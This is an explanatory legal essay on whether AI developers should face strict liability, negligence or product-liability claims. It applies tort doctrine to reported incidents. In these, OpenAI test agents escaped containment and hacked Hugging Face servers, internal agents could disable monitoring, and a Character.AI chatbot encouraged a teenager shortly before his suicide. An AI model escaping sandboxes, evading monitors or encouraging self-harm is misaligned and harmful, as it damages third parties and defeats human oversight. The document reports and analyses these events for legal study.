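Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) lists six factors for the judge to weigh: how likely harm is, how bad it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether the danger outweighs its value to the community. A plaintiff does not need to win on all six. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) instead sets two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

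In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner explained why reasonable care is so important. In 1979, American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, into a railroad tank car. The car leaked in a rail yard just outside Chicago. The authorities briefly evacuated nearby homes, and the railroad that ran the yard had to spend about $981,000 on decontamination. The railroad sued Cyanamid and won on strict liability in the trial court, but the appeals court reversed.

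Posner reasoned that the car had leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly, not because acrylonitrile corrodes steel, and that the threat of a negligence suit was enough to encourage better care. Strict liability can also encourage companies to move a dangerous activity somewhere safer, but rerouting the chemical would not have achieved much, because the rail network runs through big cities and a detour might have meant a longer trip on worse track.

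For contrast, Posner discussed an 1822 case about a balloonist who landed in a vegetable garden in New York, where the crowd that followed him trampled the plants. Balloonists could not choose where to land, however careful they were, so the best way to prevent such accidents was to fly less often or in a different place.

If good engineering would have prevented a model's escape from a sandbox, the escape is like the leaky tank car, and negligence law can deal with it. If a capable enough model can get out of any sandbox its developer builds, testing it is more like the balloon flight.

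### Applying the factors to tests and to chatbots

Suppose a court had to apply section 520 to tests like OpenAI's, in which a company weakens a highly capable model's safeguards and has the model try to break into computers.

- Likelihood of harm: OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to the complaint. That looks like a high risk, although a court would also need to know how many tests went smoothly. The factor covers only harm to people, land and physical goods, which many of these incidents may not have threatened.
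- Severity: In July the models were after the answers to a test. The same skills could do far more damage in a hospital or a power grid. This favors strict liability, but the plaintiff would be relying on accidents that have not happened.
- Reasonable care: OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. If these measures work, the risk was avoidable. But OpenAI also reported in October that agents used inside the company could disable its monitoring, as California's attorney general points out in the complaint described by Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This suggests that some risk will remain as models improve.
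- Common usage: Only a handful of companies have models this capable and test them this way, so the factor favors strict liability.
- Location: A blasting company can work far from any houses, but distance protects nobody on the internet. The closest equivalent is whether the test computers have any connection to the outside world. OpenAI's had a limited one.
- Value to the community: Tests of this kind show a developer what a model can do before its release, and they help other organizations prepare their defenses. This weighs against strict liability.

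A judge could reasonably decide either way, and the decision would probably depend on the reasonable-care factor. The Third Restatement would help the plaintiff because it leaves out the activity's location and social value. But it requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, which is hard to show from incidents that have so far involved only computers and data.

An ordinary chatbot is a much weaker candidate. Most conversations are harmless, even though a few may end in death. Safeguards can reduce the danger but not eliminate it. Location hardly matters, and many people find chatbots useful. Above all, chatbots are in common usage, even though only a few companies run them. The Third Restatement's commentary likewise treats electricity transmission as common because the wires run everywhere, although few companies do it. For the same reason, strict liability for AI agents may become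 harder to justify as more people use them, even if the agents are no safer. Shavell's objection to the common-usage requirement applies fully here.

### Whether careful developers should pay

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks advanced AI belongs in the same category as dynamite and nuclear waste. Its developers concede that their safeguards are imperfect, so some risk to other people's computers remains whatever they do. Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole award from either. Judges and juries would no longer have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires. They would still have to decide which activities the rule covers, but they could do that once for a whole class of cases.

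Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and deploying some of the most capable AI models should count as abnormally dangerous. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a plaintiff may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil also proposes punitive damages for risks of catastrophe.

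In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne similarly questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Shavell's dog-walking example also applies to running tests.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to reject strict liability for AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. His prediction seems right, especially since courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. But usefulness is a weaker argument against strict liability, because blasting is useful too and strict liability does not ban it. A company whose tests are worth more than the damage they cause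 can pay for the damage and keep testing.

Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, is among those who think negligence law is enough. On this view, courts judge what people did, so an AI system's unpredictability does not leave a gap in the law. Running or releasing a system without knowing what it will do can itself be careless, so someone can be at fault even when the system acts on its own. But a victim could not recover damages in negligence from a developer that took every reasonable precaution.

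Supporters of strict liability also point out that victims may have no way to prove what went wrong inside a model. This problem is real but easy to exaggerate. Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. An escape from a sandbox could support the same inference, since a sandbox is meant to contain the model.

Another objection is that a company strictly liable for accidents during tests, but liable only for negligence after release, might test less and release models whose dangers it had not discovered. The threat of a negligence suit for inadequate testing would offset this incentive, though perhaps not fully. The case for strict liability seems good for tests like OpenAI's if further incidents show that careful containment fails, but it seems poor for AI development in general. A state legislature could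 make that distinction more easily than a court could.

### A negligence claim by Hugging Face

OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the break-in, so Hugging Face would not have to trace the attack to a particular model or developer, as many victims of AI must. The dispute would mostly be about whether OpenAI took reasonable care and whether the law compensates the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered.

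To argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, Hugging Face could point out that it weakened the safeguards, left the test environment with a limited connection to other systems, and took days to work out what its models had done. Weakening the safeguards may have been reasonable, because a test of a model's most dangerous capabilities is less informative if the model refuses to try. But it also made strong containment and close monitoring more important, and the slow detection is harder to excuse.

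In July, OpenAI introduced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". Slower research is therefore the burden B in the Hand formula, which a court would weigh against the reduction in risk. Hugging Face could not use the new controls to prove negligence, however, because California, like the federal courts, does not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident for that purpose. Allowing that evidence would discourage repairs.

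OpenAI's best defense is that the models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. The UK Human Rights Blog compares the flaw to the hidden mine workings under Rylands's reservoir, and says OpenAI may not have been negligent if it could not reasonably have known about it. This seems generous to OpenAI, because a company that tests whether models can find unknown flaws should expect them to find some, including in the test environment. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had already described an escape from testing as possible negligence. In their hypothetical case, researchers ask a model to create a computer worm, which gets through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads around the world.

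OpenAI also had more specific warnings. Axios reported in August that the company had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that, the day before OpenAI admitted its role, it described a separate incident in which it had paused a model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. If OpenAI knew of that escape before the test began, it had notice of the danger before the July break-in, as an owner does after a dog's first bite. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

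Another break-in like the one in July will not be a surprise. A future plaintiff could cite the July reports to show that the developer knew that models can escape and what they may do next. The plaintiff could also cite the controls that OpenAI adopted after July, because those controls would predate the new accident, and compare them with the defendant's. OpenAI's competitors have read the same reports, so they would also struggle to claim ignorance. A developer that could not contain a model might even be negligent for running the test at all. Negligence law would then nearly achieve what supporters of strict liability want, at least for kinds of accident that are already known.

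### Trespass and losses without physical damage

Hugging Face could also try suing for trespass to goods (trespass to chattels in America), which covers interference with physical property, including computers. In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), which the UK Human Rights Blog describes, the High Court in London held Saudi Arabia liable for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware. No English court has yet decided a case about someone who got into a database unintentionally.

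Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness in a trespass claim, but proving intent would be very difficult because OpenAI intended to run a test, not to enter Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face would probably have to persuade a court to attribute the agents' actions to OpenAI, or show that people at OpenAI knew a break-in was likely.

American plaintiffs usually also have to prove some harm to the property. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent thousands of Intel's staff emails critical of the company. Intel lost in the California Supreme Court because the messages had neither damaged its computers nor made them work less well. Hugging Face has a better case, since the agents took full control of at least one of its machines.

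The biggest obstacle to a negligence claim may be the rule against recovering pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the plaintiff's own person or property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a standard English example, contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory while metal was melting in its furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on it. It could not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts if the power had stayed on, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

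California has a similar rule. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost earnings. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that they could not recover those losses in negligence. Courts worry that one careless act could otherwise make a company liable to an almost unlimited number of businesses. The concern is reasonable for AI, since one attack on a widely used service could interrupt work worldwide.

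Much therefore depends on whether a court would treat the harm to Hugging Face as property damage. The strongest claim would be for the cost of rebuilding a compromised server, which resembles the cost of cleaning up the rail yard in Posner's case. Copied files are more difficult because the owner still has the originals. A customer who only lost business during the platform's repair would have the weakest claim, much like the shops near the gas leak.

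Strict liability would not solve this problem, because it too has traditionally covered only physical harm. Porcaro concedes this, and suggests that courts could extend the doctrine or state legislatures could act. A statute that lets victims of data theft recover financial losses might help them more than one that removes the need to prove carelessness.

### The lawsuits and investigations so far

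The lawsuits over the break-in mostly avoid these difficulties because they seek court orders and penalties instead of damages for Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on September 29. It alleges unfair business practices and violations of the state's computer-access laws, and claims that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. It wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorized access to computers (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it does not establish LASST's claim that people at OpenAI knew about the access or willfully ignored it. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin,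 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of having "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight and of misleading the public about it (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

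One of California's claims is public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. The state does not have to prove damage to Hugging Face's property, but a break-in at one company looks more like a private wrong. The claim therefore relies heavily on the danger to critical infrastructure and the wider public.

The state also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Unless the judge counted differently, for example by the number of people misled, the requests that OpenAI change its practices and give up related profits would matter much more than the penalty.

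The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Stanciuc. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

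## Defective products and the tests for a bad design

Selling saws or cars is not an abnormally dangerous activity, because both are in common use. Since the 1960s, however, American manufacturers have been liable for some injuries from defective products even when they took all reasonable care. For much of the nineteenth century, they usually owed nothing to an injured person who had not bought the product from them.

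### From the mail coach to the power tool

On August 8, 1840, a mail coach on its way to Holyhead, in Wales, broke down and threw its driver, Winterbottom, from his seat, laming him for life. He sued Wright, who had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it safe. Winterbottom worked for a different contractor, which supplied the horses and drivers. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the Court of Exchequer rejected his claim for lack of privity, meaning that he and Wright had no contract with each other.

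The judges worried that every passenger, and even people walking along the road, could otherwise sue. Baron Alderson said that if the law went one step beyond the parties to the contract, "there is no reason why we should not go fifty". He suggested that the driver could have made himself a party to the contract, which seems unrealistic for a coachman.

Courts made a few exceptions. A seller who lied about the condition of a gun had to compensate the buyer's injured son, and New York courts allowed claims over things that were dangerous in themselves, such as mislabeled poison. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo extended that exception so far that it became the general rule. Donald MacPherson was in his Buick, going about eight miles an hour, when the spokes of a wooden wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer. Buick had not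 tested the wheel, which it had bought from a reputable company. That company had supplied Buick with 80,000 other wheels, none of which had proved defective.

Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care over any product likely to endanger people if badly made, when the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without further tests. He noted that Buick's only customer, the dealer, was the one person almost certain not to use the car. MacPherson could therefore sue Buick for negligence without a contract, which Winterbottom could not do. The House of Lords took the same step for England in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), although Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, still relied on *Winterbottom*.

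The victim still had to prove carelessness. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand deeply. Someone at the restaurant threw away the pieces, and she could not identify anything the bottler had done wrong. *Strict Products Liability Unbound*, a history of the case, notes that she had received $42.60 in workers' compensation before a jury awarded her $2,900.

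In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court of California upheld the award because bottles do not ordinarily explode if the bottler has taken care. An engineer had testified that the bottle manufacturer's tests were almost infallible. The manufacturer subjected about one new bottle in every 600 to more than nine times the normal pressure. But the bottling company also refilled old bottles, which nobody tested again. The jury could infer negligence from this evidence, even though the company had shown it took considerable precautions. Because of this kind of inference, known as *res ipsa loquitur*, Escola did not have to identify a careless act.

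Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the negligence requirement altogether. He gave several reasons.

- Manufacturers can anticipate some dangers and stop others from recurring, while the public cannot.
- An injury can ruin one person, but a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers through prices.
- Victims rarely know enough about a factory to show what went wrong in it. If juries can infer negligence however strong the evidence of care, they are already imposing strict liability, and courts should do so openly.
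- Shops already had to compensate customers for unsafe goods under an implied warranty, a promise of quality that the law adds to a sale. They could then recover the money from their own suppliers. A direct suit against the manufacturer would avoid this chain of lawsuits.
- Mass production and advertising had led consumers to trust brands instead of inspecting goods for themselves.

Traynor's argument about insurance would also justify liability for injuries from products without defects, since a manufacturer could insure against those too. But he limited liability to defective products in normal use.

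Nineteen years later, Traynor wrote for a unanimous court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. A piece of wood he was turning on it flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate screws, which let the machine loosen as it vibrated. A jury awarded him $65,000. But he had taken about ten and a half months to notify the manufacturer that it had broken the promises in its brochure, and the manufacturer argued that this was too late.

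The court upheld the award and decided that the notice rule did not apply. It said that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect injures someone. Greenman had to prove only that a defect he did not know about had injured him while he was using the machine as intended. He did not need to prove negligence, a contract with the manufacturer or a broken promise.

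The American Law Institute adopted a similar rule in 1965 as section 402A of the Restatement (Second), and courts in the great majority of states have followed it. The section covers anyone in the business of selling the product, so a user who did not buy it could now sue the shop as well as the manufacturer. The seller is liable even after taking "all possible care", but only if the product was "unreasonably dangerous" and already defective when it left the seller. A Kentucky opinion reprinted by Open Textbooks later extended the section to bystanders whose injuries were reasonably foreseeable, the kind of expansion that Baron Alderson had feared.

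### Three kinds of defect

Section 402A did not distinguish between kinds of defect. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, defines three kinds, and CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* sets them out.

- Manufacturing defect: the product departs from its intended design, like a saw that leaves the factory with a cracked blade. The manufacturer is liable however careful it was.
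- Design defect: a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Every unit has the same flaw.
- Warning defect: reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

A plaintiff has to choose the right kind of claim. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas builder said the rear axle of his new pickup had come loose and made him crash. Ford said the crash had knocked the axle loose. The jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded him $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Without that question, the jury might have found Ford liable for the truck's design, which in Texas requires proof of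 a safer alternative.

Strict liability works well for manufacturing defects because a court can compare the product with the company's own plans, but there is no such standard for judging the design itself. According to Pushaw, the legal historian George Priest argues that the drafters of section 402A mainly had manufacturing defects in mind. If so, courts had to work out for themselves what strict liability for a design could mean.

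### The consumer-expectations test

Their first answer came from the official comments on section 402A, which InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints. A product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous, because everybody knows it makes people drunk. Whiskey is unreasonably dangerous if it contains a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a by-product of fermentation.

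The consumer expectations test works well for an exploding bottle, but most people have no useful expectations about how a car's frame should bend in a collision at a particular speed. A jury may then have little more than sympathy to guide it. The test can also favor the manufacturer when a machine's danger is obvious, because consumers will expect it.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court let plaintiffs prove a design defect either by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court required the second method whenever the jury needs experts to explain whether the design was defective.

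### The risk-utility test and a saw without a guard

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have cut the product's risks at an acceptable cost. In an example with invented numbers, a company plans to sell 100,000 table saws and can choose among three designs. Each injury causes a loss of $50,000.

| Design | Extra cost per saw | Injuries per 100,000 saws | Expected harm per saw | Extra cost plus harm |
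| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | $0 | 100 | $50 | $50 |
| Guard | $20 | 20 | $10 | $30 |
| Guard and automatic brake | $170 | 4 | $2 | $172 |

The guard costs $20 and prevents $40 of expected harm, so the saw without a guard is defective. The brake costs another $150 but prevents only $8 more of expected harm, so a saw with a guard but no brake is not defective. A court applying the Hand formula in a negligence case would compare the same amounts and reach the same conclusions.

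If the company sells the saw with only a guard, 20 people will still be injured, and none of them can recover for a design defect. Under fully strict liability, the company would owe them $1 million in total. The company would have to pay for injuries caused by a hidden crack in a guard, even if no reasonable inspection could have found it, because that is a manufacturing defect.

If the company sells the saw without a guard, 100 people will be injured, but the guard would have protected only 80 of them. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that the Restatement (Third) requires the plaintiff to prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented the accident. Someone hit in the eye by a splinter may have trouble proving that a blade guard would have helped. The plaintiff usually needs an engineer as an expert witness, so a suit over a minor injury may cost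 more than the plaintiff could recover.

A real court would also consider losses that are harder to value in money. A guard might block some cuts or make the saw awkward to use, and the two sides' lawyers would disagree about what that inconvenience is worth. The alternative should also be a safer version of the same product. A hand saw would avoid the danger of a motor, but it is a different product.

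Under the Restatement (Third), a court generally cannot avoid this comparison by declaring a whole category of common products too dangerous to sell. Above-ground swimming pools injure people, but a plaintiff normally has to show a better pool design, a flaw in the particular pool or an inadequate warning. Courts have mostly let legislatures and regulators decide whether people should be able to buy such products.

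*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) points to a large literature that treats design and warning defects as hardly different from fault. Some differences remain. The jury evaluates the product instead of its designers' conduct, and a shop can be liable for a design it had no part in choosing. Under *Barker*, once a plaintiff in California shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence about costs is poor.

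### Misuse, obvious dangers and unknown risks

*Greenman* covered only injuries from using a machine as intended. Under the comments on section 402A, a seller is also not liable if it delivers a safe product and someone's later mishandling makes it dangerous. But the Restatement (Third)'s test covers foreseeable risks, which include foreseeable misuse. A saw's designer should expect users to reach for scraps of wood near the blade. A user who cuts off a well-fastened guard has a much weaker claim, unless the guard made ordinary work so difficult that the manufacturer should have expected people to remove it.

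A bare spinning blade is obviously dangerous. Under the consumer-expectations test, that could defeat the claim of someone who loses a finger to it. Under the risk-utility test, obviousness is one factor, because users who understand a risk can take some care to avoid it. It should not be decisive, since people who know a blade is sharp still slip. Obviousness is a better defense against a claim about warnings, because users would learn nothing new from a label.

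Manufacturers also use the state-of-the-art defense, arguing that nobody could have known about the danger, or made the product safer, when they sold it. A comment on section 402A, reproduced in LSU's *Comment k*, gives the example of the rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. Such a product is not defective if the company prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings.

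New Jersey's highest court briefly went much further. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), it allowed claims for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have known of it at the time of sale. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, it substantially limited that ruling. An unknowable danger is perhaps the clearest test of whether liability is really strict, since a manufacturer cannot warn of or design against a risk that nobody could discover. Traynor's insurance argument would still support compensation, though insurers also struggle to price risks they cannot foresee.

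The Restatement (Third) favored manufacturers by limiting design and warning claims to foreseeable risks. *Congruity of Second and Third Torts Restatements* (2009) concedes that, for people who care most about compensating victims and spreading losses, this was a retreat from strict liability at its height.

### Who answers for a defective part

Buick could not avoid liability by blaming the company that made its wheels, because it sold the finished car and so had to test the parts. Cardozo left open whether MacPherson could have sued the wheel's manufacturer instead. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that strict liability covers defects "regardless of their source", so the manufacturer of a finished product cannot escape liability by tracing the defect to a supplier's part.

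A supplier is liable if its part was defective. If the part was sound, section 5 of the Restatement (Third) makes the supplier liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. A company that sells a good electric motor to a saw manufacturer is not liable just because the manufacturer leaves off the blade guard. The motor company could be liable if its engineers helped design the saw and chose a layout with no room for a guard.

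This rule puts responsibility on the company that can see the whole product. Otherwise, a company that sells one type of motor for saws, fans and pumps would have to study every machine its customers build. But the rule can leave a victim without compensation if the saw manufacturer is bankrupt and only the motor company has money.

### Whether product liability makes products safer

Traynor expected strict liability to reduce accidents. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubt that it does so for widely sold products. A car company whose cars hurt people will lose customers, and regulators already require many safety features. Liability reduces accidents only if it adds to those pressures. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. If neither consumers nor regulators understand its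 value, the threat of a lawsuit might persuade manufacturers to fit it, though a court might not recognize its value either.

They then review studies of three industries.

- Small aircraft: manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates had been falling for years, and they fell more slowly after liability expanded.
- Cars: John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on deaths between 1950 and 1988. In five case studies, he concluded that liability had sometimes hastened a safety improvement but had never been necessary for one.
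- The vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus: lawsuits rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same, but its price rose twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children received it.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that legal expenses exceed a dollar for every dollar victims receive. These expenses raise prices and can stop people from buying things worth having. In their example, a widget costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. If the manufacturer and the consumer each expect to spend 40 cents on litigation, the widget effectively costs $11.80. Someone who values it at $11.50 will not buy it, although it is worth 50 cents more to them than its production cost and expected harm combined.

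John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, law professors at Harvard and Fordham, reply that this evidence cannot support such a broad conclusion. The industry studies mostly concern the shift from negligence to liability for defects. None of them covers a legal system in which a manufacturer could carelessly sell a toaster that catches fire and owe the buyer nothing. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual. Aircraft manufacturers have strong reasons to prevent crashes even without lawsuits, and biology limits how far a company can redesign a vaccine.

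Goldberg and Zipursky also cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large companies. The executives said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or concern for reputation did, though it often gave them no clear idea of what to change. Executives' statements are weaker evidence than accident rates, but a small improvement may not show up in accident rates. Lawsuits may also strengthen the effects of regulation and concern for reputation by uncovering dangers that regulators and reporters then pursue. Without lawsuits, consumers can learn of a danger too late. Defective Firestone tires, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths before the company recalled them.

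The reply successfully defends negligence claims but is less successful in defending strict liability. Studies may find that strict liability has little effect on product design, because designs should not change much if the risk-utility test requires nearly the same precautions as negligence. Polinsky and Shavell answer the reply in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, where they maintain that the costs of product liability probably exceed its benefits for many products.

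A change in the law on small aircraft allowed a more direct test. Sales of new planes had fallen from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 in 1988. Manufacturers blamed the cost of liability, and Cessna stopped making most of its light planes in 1986. In 1994, Congress barred most suits against a small plane's manufacturer once the plane is 18 years old. Cessna's chief executive then announced that the company would resume making three single-engine models.

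In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used that age limit to study what happens when liability ends. They compared planes before and after age 18 and found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was exempt. They also found signs that owners and pilots took more care. They argue that people who can no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer have more reason to protect themselves.

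This is good evidence that liability can make users less careful, at least when they have as much control over safety as a pilot does. It is much weaker evidence about how manufacturers design new planes, since they still face 18 years of possible lawsuits over each one. It also cannot show what happens to people who had no control over the product. Polinsky and Shavell themselves accept that the case for liability is stronger when a product injures strangers, because customers may keep buying a product that only hurts other people.

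## Chatbot deaths and the question whether a chatbot is a product

Since 2024, families in several American states have sued chatbot companies after a relative died by suicide. Most of them claim, among other things, that the chatbot was a defective product. Strict liability for defects does not cover services or ideas, so the companies can reply that a chatbot is a service or that its output is ideas. Courts began separating goods from ideas in earlier cases about books and maps.

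### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical chart

Two readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became severely ill after eating wild mushrooms they had picked with its help. They sued the publisher, and in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim. The judges reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. The readers might have had a product liability claim if toxic ink had made them ill.

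Courts had already treated pilots' charts differently. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), the owner of a crashed aircraft sued the publisher of a chart that left out the highest ground near an airport. A California appeals court held that strict liability could apply, because few things on sale are more dangerous than a navigation aid with such an omission. The judges in *Winter* accepted the chart cases. They thought a pilot uses a chart directly, like a piece of equipment. In their view, the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a chart, and was "pure thought and expression".

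The distinction is thin, since both publishers printed wrong information that users relied on for their safety. But courts have followed *Winter* and rejected product liability claims over travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books. They have also rejected claims that violent films and video games were defective products for inspiring killings.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, points out in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that an AI system has already put someone in the hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom. People can use such a system directly, as a pilot uses a chart, but it may answer in sentences, as a guidebook does. The judges in *Winter* remarked in passing that software might be like a defective chart if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". That reasoning could cover a mushroom identifier, but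 it is harder to apply to a conversation about someone's despair, which has no single correct result.

### Features and content on social media

The same question arose on a much larger scale when hundreds of young users and their parents sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that addictive design had led to depression, eating disorders and self-harm. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court held that the platforms were not products.

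Kuhl compared applying product liability to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", and gave three reasons. First, a platform is intangible and does not resemble the mass-produced goods for which courts invented product liability, because an algorithm adapts it to each user. Second, it has no fixed purpose against which a jury could measure a defect. Everyone expects a lawnmower to cut grass, but a grandmother may use a platform only to see family photographs while a business uses it to find customers. Third, the plaintiffs were complaining about the companies' conduct. They alleged that the companies had knowingly designed the platforms to keep children online, which Kuhl thought a jury could judge better under negligence law.

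She therefore dismissed the product claims but let the negligence claim proceed against every company, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks. In November 2025, a California judge refused to end the litigation before trial and sent three cases to test trials, the first due to begin on January 27, 2026 (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

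A federal judge in California handling similar suits asked whether each feature of the platforms was more like a tangible object or an idea. According to Sharkey, she found that the alleged defects, which included endless feeds and missing limits on screen time, were similar enough to tangible products. This approach makes most sense for features that work the same way whatever the user is watching. A time limit cuts off cooking videos and dieting videos alike, just as a blade guard protects the user whatever wood is being sawn.

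A Florida trial court had reasoned similarly in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app, which required drivers to look at their phones. The court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned its design and not any idea it conveyed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether the suit could proceed.

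Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically or sexually, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell's parents took away his phone, but he found it five days later and wrote to the character that he could come home to her right away. The character encouraged him to, and he died shortly afterwards.

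Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The complaints she treated as being about design included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as writing "uhm" and appearing to type. Those she treated as being about what the characters wrote included the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide.

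She added that only the alleged design defects made the harmful conversations possible. This reasoning works well for age checks, which could have kept children out or given them a safer version. Human mannerisms are harder to classify because they are part of what a fictional character expresses. A chatbot's replies also come directly from how its developer trained it, unlike a book's argument, which doesn't depend on the binding. A lawyer could therefore redescribe almost any complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about its design. If courts accept every such description, the distinction drawn in *Winter* will have little effect.

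Conway allowed most of the other claims to continue but dismissed one for intentionally causing emotional distress. In Florida, a defendant usually has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person, as a hospital might. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies did not have custody of her son. However, the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control, which was enough for a duty of care.

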